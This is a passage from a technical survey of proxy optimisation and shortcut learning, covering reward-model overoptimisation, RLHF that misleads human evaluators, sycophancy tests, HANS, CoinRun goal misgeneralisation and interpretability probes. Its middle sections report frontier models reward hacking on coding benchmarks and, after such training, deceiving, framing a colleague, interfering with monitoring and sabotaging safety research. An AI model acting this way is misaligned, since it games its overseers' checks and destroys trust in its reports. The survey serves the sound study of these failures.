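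Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, no method can improve average quality by more than

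σ √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Moving further from the starting model raises this limit until the KL reaches about ln(2pM), after which the data cannot support any further gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain in gold score rose almost exactly in proportion to √(ln M). For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted nearly as well, but M and √M did not. If the peak gain is proportional to √(ln M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it by only 40%. The researchers have not yet tried human preferences or actual policy training.

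Their theory explains why the gain stops, but not why quality then falls. The reward model in their proof scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so an answer the data provide no information about gets an average score. Optimising against such scores never lowers expected quality. But real reward models extrapolate, and can give unfamiliar answers very high scores.

### Human approval and correctness

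A gold model can show that a reward model departs from its labels, but not that the labels depart from what people want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval with correctness on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

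| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They spent at least as much time on the outputs of the trained models, so reduced effort doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

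In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show about ordinary RLHF. They found from the code that the question-answering model had received only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training, and the reward models none of it. The model often lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument. When they supplied the full text, used a newer language model and made other changes, reward and correctness rose together. They ran this experiment in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues reply that truncated inputs are common in practice and that real supervisors often cannot check long sources.

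The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding unchecked answers can make wrong answers more convincing, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens when both the model and the reward model have the information they need.

### Rewards computed by a program

For many coding tasks, developers replace the reward model with automatic tests. Flattery doesn't affect whether a program passes. But tests check only some of what the task requires, and models have learned to pass them without doing the task. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

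How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the model and the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports it in 0.7% of OpenAI's o3 runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3's access to the full scoring code on RE-Bench may have contributed. Misunderstanding the task does not explain every case, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

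*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, even on clearly specified problems. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects later figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of runs on an early version of one benchmark, though many attempts may have failed. The coding-tool company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successes as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. In its own report, Cursor adds that Opus 4.8's score on a related benchmark fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under stricter conditions. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reports that this model had the largest such gap on SWE-bench Pro.

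It is unclear whether more capable models reward hack more often. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks, though Rogero reports that Claude models were an exception. *EvilGenie* found less reward hacking among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had just moved to harder tasks. A model that can solve a task honestly gains less by cheating on it, so cheating may become rarer on a fixed set of tasks while persisting on new ones.

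### Effects on wider behaviour

According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in training, learning to cheat on coding tests sharply increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. This suggests that the damage came more from learning to break rules than from the hacks themselves, although researchers do not fully understand why the remedy works.

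*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found weaker effects. Most of the models learned to reward hack, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average over six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them. The same model also misbehaved slightly more after training on tasks that could not be hacked. In two larger models, training on documents about reward hacking increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found.

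*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tested versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to reward hack. The models showed some misaligned behaviours but scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Evidently, reward hacking can spread into other behaviour but does not always do so. Anthropic has not published the details of its training, so outsiders cannot easily find out why the results differed.

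### Finding the turning point

On the best-of-N curve, quality peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point a higher reward is a bad sign. In the numerical example, the peak corresponds to choosing among 147 answers. An answer chosen from 1,000 has a higher reward than one chosen from 147 but is slightly worse on average, though still much better than one chosen at random. The selected answers become worse than random ones only beyond twice the peak distance.

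The odds argument applies to a single answer. In the opening example, about one answer in 3.5 million earns a reward above 5 through real quality, while one in 1,000 gets it through the flaw. A reward above 5 is therefore almost certainly undeserved, whereas any lower reward reflects real quality. METR used this reasoning on RE-Bench, checking runs with implausibly high scores by hand. The method produced many false alarms, and it missed hacks that did not raise the score. It did not work on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1 and a legitimate pass looks the same as a hacked one.

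The reward curve does not show when quality peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in practice, where a run looks healthy while its scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Training loss is little better. In *EvalStop* (2026), a detector that watched only for a plateau in the loss caught 38.3% of the runs that were reward hacking but also flagged 24.7% of the healthy ones, so an alarm raised the odds of reward hacking by a factor of only about 1.6. A detector that used a separate evaluation flagged 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were correct.

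Developers can choose a cautious stopping point without a second measure, but they cannot tell how close it is to the peak. Gao and colleagues could estimate the α and β in their formula only from gold scores. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derive depends on p, which nobody knows for real prompts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a pessimistic stopping rule, which avoids the decline by assuming a limit on how far the reward can depart from the true goal. The rule often stops too soon and gives up some true reward.

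A second measure helps only if it does not share the first one's errors. Human approval did share them in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where it rose along with the training reward. *SpecBench* (2026) uses two sets of tests for the same program. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones check whether the features work together. The gap between the two pass rates shows how far the visible score overstates how well the program works, but it does not show why. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out.

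Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance into k such rounds would add β · d · ln k to the final gold score. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New comparisons can correct a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers, but not a bias that the raters keep showing, such as a preference for agreement.

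## Tests on inputs where the cue and the task disagree

A network that recognises cows and a network that recognises grass give the same answer to most photographs of cows, so ordinary held-out photographs hardly distinguish them, but a photograph of a cow on a beach does. A *conflict set* is a set of test inputs built so that the shortcut and the intended task require different outputs. Researchers must compare many models to see an inverse relation between familiar and shifted accuracy, but they can use a conflict set to test a single model. They can also test a single cloned policy with the action-predictability ratio, though it detects only one shortcut.

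### Building the test

The tester starts by naming a cue, here the grass, and then changes that cue and nothing else. Suppose she cuts 200 cows out of photographs and pastes each one onto a meadow and onto a beach. The right answer is "cow" both times, and any traces of the pasting affect both pictures. The network then gives these results:

| | Right on sand | Wrong on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Right on grass | 120 | 68 |
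| Wrong on grass | 4 | 8 |

It recognises 188 cows on grass (94%) and 124 on sand (62%), a difference of 32 percentage points. Because the same cows appear on both backgrounds, the uncertainty depends on the cows that the network gets right on only one of them. With b = 68 and c = 4 such cows out of n = 200, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 0.036,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 25 to 39 points.

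The tester also shows the pictures to people. If they recognise 197 cows on grass and 195 on sand, the beach pictures are a fair test. If people also did much worse on sand, the problem would be in the pictures, and the gap in the network's scores would be little evidence about the network.

A third version on a plain grey background helps to explain the gap. If the network also recognised only 62% of the cows on grey, it would need to see grass. If it recognised 90%, the sand would be causing the extra errors, perhaps by pushing the network towards "camel", which would show up in its wrong answers.

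### Worst-group accuracy

If 95% of the cows in the ordinary held-out set stand on grass and the rest on beaches, the network's accuracy on that set is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 62%, or 92.4%. A second network that recognised 91% of cows on either background would score lower, although it is far better on beaches.

Worst-group accuracy, a network's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst, reverses this ranking. The first network scores 62% and the second 91% when the groups are cows on grass and cows on sand.

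This measure is noisier than an average. Only 50 of the 1,000 held-out cows stand on sand, so the confidence interval for the 62% accuracy on them is about 13 points either way. Taking the minimum over many groups also makes a model look worse than it is. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups and every group has 50 examples, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 81.5%. Someone also has to define the groups, and group averages can hide a failure that affects only part of each group, as on the chest X-rays, just as the overall average does.

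### HANS: sentences that share their words

The classic conflict set for language is HANS, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". The researchers suspected that models answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. Such a model would also wrongly answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

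The standard training set, MNLI, does little to discourage use of the word-overlap rule. Of its 392,702 examples, 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it, so a model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. The intended task fits the data better than the shortcut, but by so little that this is close to underspecification.

HANS covers three versions of the cue: the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete clause. For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which the cue gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a sentence just for being implausible, such as "The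 books read the students." They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

They tested four models, all trained on MNLI. The ranges cover the three versions of the cue:

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, cue right | HANS, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
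| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT (pretrained on much more text) | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

BERT's accuracies on the six separate groups show that it predicts entailment for nearly every example in HANS. Its worst-group accuracy is 4%, but its average over the groups is about 55%, which on its own looks like guessing.

Each group contains 5,000 sentence pairs, so sampling error is tiny, but the pairs come from only five templates. For the first version of the cue, BERT's accuracy where the cue is wrong ranged from 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped to 39% on sentences with "and". The 16% average therefore depends a lot on the choice of templates.

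Crowdworkers also found HANS hard. They were right 76% of the time, even after the researchers dropped 105 of the 200 for failing simple control questions. In an earlier study, people scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), so they were not relying on the cue.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% in every group, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. So the network was capable of learning to handle these sentences, but its ordinary test score was almost no help in telling whether it had.

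### CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

With agents, testers can move the object that earns the reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right and going for the coin earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles and enemies.

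In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider a skilled agent with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because it can reach states that an incompetent agent never would.

A raw success rate can hide the failure, because an agent moving right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the standard agent's better avoidance of lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by measuring how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

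Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more variation helped further. With 2% of the coins moved, an agent could gain only a little extra reward by learning to seek them. If an agent that ignores coins still hits 55.5% of the moved ones, it misses only about 0.9% of all coins. An average training reward of 99% could therefore have come from an agent that seeks coins or from one that ignores them.

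How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level. But in a maze where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with cheese at various places near the top right corner kept heading for that corner unless the training area was quite large.

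"Go right" was a guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned, since it might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The system also has a *critic*, which estimates future reward to guide the agent's training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic and the agent's policy had learned different proxies from the same levels.

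### Orbits: a new question about familiar data

Some proxies agree with the intended task on every input of the original kind, and the tester has to ask a different question to separate them. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on a planet,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

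In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. On held-out systems, its R², the share of the variation it explained, was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach on this task because planets move little between observations. Based on the study's error figures, a forecast that repeats each planet's last position would explain about 99.8% of the variation around the orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that forecast's.

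The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the force and tested how it extrapolated to other points. They summarised the results with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

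A similar test on the board game Othello suggested what such models learn instead. The models' top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves, and a model needs to know only the allowed moves to predict a legal one.

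Two later studies dispute what the orbit result means. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed what the model had learned instead of revealing it. They repeated the experiment and estimated the force from the original model's internal activity, without changing the model. These estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the model's own answers after the extra training. In the training examples they reproduced, every star had the same mass, so the extra training did little to preserve a general rule. The comparison method cannot settle this, because it had not learned anything earlier that it could lose. But a model can contain information about the force without using it on a new task, and Vafa and colleagues set out to test whether the model used it.

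In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the original model received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. They trained new models on ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100, the model's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The model given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so here the model with the better fit was the one that encoded Newton's force less well.

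Whether this counts as a failure depends on the intended task. A single planet orbiting a sun follows an ellipse, so a model that fits ellipses predicts such orbits well. But fitting ellipses is a proxy if the designers wanted a model of gravity that also works when a third body pulls on the planet.

### Current language models

For language models, the cue is often something that the user says. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, put the same question to a model twice, once with a remark that favours one answer and once with a remark against it. The remarks contain no evidence, so a model that is doing the task should answer the same way both times. The tester doesn't even need to know the right answer, which makes the method usable for moral and political questions. The score is

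S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)],

where P₊ is how often the model gives the answer when the user favours it, P₋ is how often it does so when the user opposes it, and τ is a millionth, added to avoid division by zero.

Six models were tested on 500 questions from each of three datasets. On Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, Mistral Large 3 had the highest average score, 0.52 (a ratio of about 3.3), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 0.13 (a ratio of about 1.35). On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero, so it tended to contradict the user, which is also a way of depending on the cue.

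Very high scores should be interpreted with care because a few answers can change them greatly. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition when choosing the better of two answers, which is possible only if it essentially never gave the reference answer when the user opposed it. If it had given the reference answer to just one such question in 500, the score would have been about 2.7. The two percentages used to calculate the score are more informative than the score itself, which is the logarithm of their ratio.

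*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models by replaying a conversation with and without a single line of pushback from the user. The replay without pushback served as a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than at baseline when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge that named no alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more affected by the challenge (21.7 points) than by the opinion (13.1). Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were practically unrelated, so a model that resists one may not resist the other.

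Here too, the effect varied widely between stories. The opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's answers by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers had already been divided. The shift for a user with a hard moral question would be closer to the second figure.

A changed answer is also not always a failure, so a test that counts only changes can't distinguish self-correction from giving in to the opposing opinion. On arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang knew the right answers, the opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points, and the model often redid the calculation in writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly without showing any working.

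Other conflict tests give a model evidence that contradicts what it learned in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an imaginary world in which force produces speed instead of acceleration, so an object released from a moving hand falls straight down. The model gets twelve observations from this world and has to work out the rules without using words such as "mass" or "gravity". A model that recites Newton's laws will contradict the observations.

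### How the test itself can go wrong

A model that has learned the task may still fail on a conflict set because the inputs are strange. Some HANS sentences are ones that people also tend to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived". Similarly, if an agent falls into lava on the way to a moved coin, that doesn't show that it learned a different goal. It helps to include equally strange inputs on which the cue and the task agree, as HANS does, and to check the direction of the errors. A confused model should make mistakes in both directions, but when the models tested on HANS were wrong, they had nearly always answered yes.

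The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has learned the task because it passes the test, when it has only switched to a second shortcut. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like examples again but left out certain types of sentence. BERT had originally got every passive sentence right when the correct answer was yes. After retraining in which the only passives had the answer no, it got all the passives whose answer was yes wrong. It had apparently learned to answer no when it saw a passive. Another research group's test sentences compare two things. On those where word overlap misleads, training on the full HANS-like set raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

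The tester also has to think of the cue before testing for it. For example, someone has to suspect that the tube in a chest X-ray matters before editing it out. The search that Salaudeen and colleagues ran does not require naming a cue, but it does require a large collection of models.

Finally, once a test is published, methods can be built to exploit it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures. Its creators had noticed that models guessed answers from a question's first few words, so they made answers that were common in training rare in the test, and vice versa. The reversal was so regular that Teney, Kafle and colleagues could exploit it with a program that ignored the picture. The program read the opening words and drew an answer at random, with the training frequencies inverted. It scored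 83% on yes/no questions in the test set, against 73% for the best of the published methods they compared, but 55% on yes/no questions held out from the training data.

Researchers may not have meant to exploit VQA-CP. It had no separate set for tuning, so most of them tuned their models on the test set, which favored settings that happened to reverse the training pattern. They checked performance on familiar data only after retraining on a more balanced dataset, which hid the drop in performance. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both familiar and shifted data, and building tests with several kinds and degrees of shift. A test set in which the cue and the task always disagree has the same weakness as VQA-CP, because a model can pass it by doing the opposite of what the cue suggests.

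### What a pass shows about a goal

Suppose a new CoinRun agent collects the moved coin in all of 20 test levels. If an agent that wants coins gets them 95% of the time and an agent that goes right gets them 55.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is

(0.95 / 0.555)²⁰ ≈ 47,000.

These 20 successes practically rule out "go right", but they don't change the odds between "get the coin" and "go to the round yellow thing", because both predict all 20.

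Varied tests can at least show that an agent is pursuing some goal, since a fixed habit will not bring it to the same result from many starting points. Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that an agent is goal-directed by comparing how probable its path is if it is trying to reach some goal with how probable the path is if it is following a fixed rule from situations to actions. In a small grid world, an agent that always found the target and an agent that always went to the target's old location both scored 0.9999. An agent that had memorised a route and got lost elsewhere scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each.

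Another of their maze experiments shows that varying one regularity in training can leave another in place. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line that was in a different place in every maze, so the agent could not have succeeded by memorising a location. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Because the line was always yellow in training, the reward could not distinguish a preference for lines from a preference for yellow things, wherever the line was placed.

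## Signs during training and inside the model

Even when researchers don't suspect a particular cue, they can check the order in which a network fits its training examples, and the network's internal activity, for signs that it hasn't learned the intended task.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels in two image collections with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the network's answers still differed from many of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. As training continued, a tiny change to the image could also flip the network's answer for a growing share of held-out images. Engineers can measure this share without knowing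 any correct labels, but it also rises during training on clean data, so on its own it is weak evidence that a network is fitting wrong labels.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained an image network on CIFAR10 photographs after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first, the network predicted the correct label for many of the mislabelled photographs, but it later memorised the wrong labels.

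This happens because the examples pull on the model with different strengths as training goes on. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss for one class is the average over all examples of

x · (p − y),

where x is the input, p is the probability the model gives to the class, and y is 1 if the label names that class and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 photographs show cats, but 40 of them have the label "dog". An untrained model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 every time, so each photograph pulls with a strength of 0.5. Sixty pull towards "cat" and 40 towards "dog", and the model starts to associate whatever the photographs have in common with "cat". When the probability reaches 0.6, the pulls balance, because 60 × 0.4 = 40 × 0.6. After that, the model can reduce its loss only by using details of individual photographs, and each wrong label pulls harder than each right one.

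Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through both stages if the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Late gains in training fit are therefore more suspect than early ones. The researchers acted on this by adding a training term that keeps the model close to a running average of its own earlier answers. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the term raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. On Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites of which an estimated 38.5% have wrong labels, accuracy rose less, from 69.1% to 72.9%.

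The order reverses when the wrong label is more common. If labellers label 70 of 100 huskies as wolves, then by the same calculation the model learns "wolf" first and memorises the 30 correct labels late.

Easy shortcuts are another exception, because of the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues studied. The brake light is a single bright spot, so a network would probably learn to use it long before it learned to recognise pedestrians. Stopping training early would then leave a network that relies on the brake light and hasn't learned to recognise pedestrians.

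### When a small network does too well

If models learn easy shortcuts first, surprisingly easy success is a warning. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) argue that a problem engineers have struggled with for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. They therefore train a very small network on the same data as a large one. If the small network does almost as well, the data probably contain a shortcut.

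They tried this on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the digit, and on photographs from Tiny ImageNet in which each of 200 classes had its own artificial texture:

| Trained on | Tested on | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | ordinary digits | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Coloured digits | coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Coloured digits | ordinary digits | 61.7% | 38.4% |
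| Ordinary photographs | ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% |
| Textured photographs | textured photographs | 70.1% | 88.0% |
| Textured photographs | ordinary photographs | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The warning is clear for the photographs. A network that can otherwise hardly recognise anything gets 70% right, and the large network trained on the same pictures does no better than chance when the textures are removed. The warning is much less clear for the digits, because the small network gets 91% right without any shortcut. An engineer who had only the coloured digits could not tell whether its 97% came from a shortcut or from an easy task.

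The small network can also point to individual examples. Dagaev and colleagues gave each training example the weight

w = 1 − p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the small network gives to the example's label. An image that the small network classifies with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4. They then trained a large network with these weights.

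To test the method, the researchers took all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR10 and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. The shortcut was either a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint pattern of noise. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the shortcut agreed with the class and badly when the researchers swapped it. After weighted training, accuracy was similarly high whether the shortcut was helpful, misleading or absent.

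The method depends on the first network being small. Given only the weights, a simple classifier could tell whether an image had a shortcut about 91% of the time. When the weights came from a large network instead, its accuracy fell to 70%, which is no better than always answering "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none.

The method helps less when the task is easy, such as telling frogs from ships. The small network probably learns some of the real difference between the classes, so the weighting also suppresses useful examples. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees a suitable small network. They suggest judging by the problem. For example, they would be suspicious if a one-layer network could classify medical images.

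This method also gives a high weight to examples with randomly wrong labels, because a small network gives those labels a low probability. Suppose 1% of images have wrong labels and a weight of 0.8, 30% have a shortcut and a weight of 0.02, and the rest have a weight of 0.4. The wrongly labelled 1% then accounts for 2.8% of the total weight. Liu and colleagues distrust what a network fits late, whereas this method gives less weight to what a network fits easily, so an engineer has to know whether wrong labels or shortcuts are the more likely problem in the data.

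### Features that a network has but does not use

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that property, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to remove or change that information and see whether the network's answer changes.

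Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found networks that had learned the features needed for the intended task but hardly used them. They adapted pictures from Shah and colleagues, each showing an easy digit above a harder image. If the digit always matched the label in training, the network got every picture wrong in the worst group of a test set where the digit and the lower image could disagree. Yet a probe could identify the lower image from the network's activity with high accuracy when that image was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or a truck, the probe worked well only if the digit had not matched the label in a few training pictures.

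Removing a cue from the input can give misleading results. After the upper digit is blacked out, the network may still be answering from the upper half rather than the lower image. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a black area looks more like a one.

On Waterbirds, a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, which rose to 94% when the same test birds were shown on plain grey. Much of its ability to recognize birds may have come from earlier training on ImageNet. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds, although its bird training contained no backgrounds. A low score on such pictures can therefore result from unfamiliar backgrounds as well as from a shortcut.

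#### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of features. Suppose b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. A network that uses the score b + 2g follows the background whenever the two disagree, even if b is always correct. Changing the score to 2b + g would make it follow the bird, without any change to the rest of the network.

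Kirichenko and colleagues therefore discarded the last layer of trained networks and fitted a new one on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common. The averages below weight the groups by how common they are in the training data:

| Task | Cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
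| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | words such as "no" | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | group mentioned | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The large recovery on Waterbirds and CelebA shows that these networks had learned the task's features but gave more weight to the cue. Average accuracy fell on every task, so an engineer who chose the last layer with the better fit would have kept the original.

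Some reliance on shortcuts comes from layers before the last. For example, image networks often rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on images without useful textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network is trained on such images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

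Last-layer retraining also requires balanced groups, so someone has to know the cue already.

### Deleting a shortcut without naming it first

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed a shortcut from a classifier without using any examples that distinguished the shortcut from the intended task. The classifier predicted from short biographies whether a person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender and profession fitted the labels equally well.

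They looked inside with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. It writes the activity x at some point in the model as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a *feature*, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is what the autoencoder fails to capture. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a few features are active at once.

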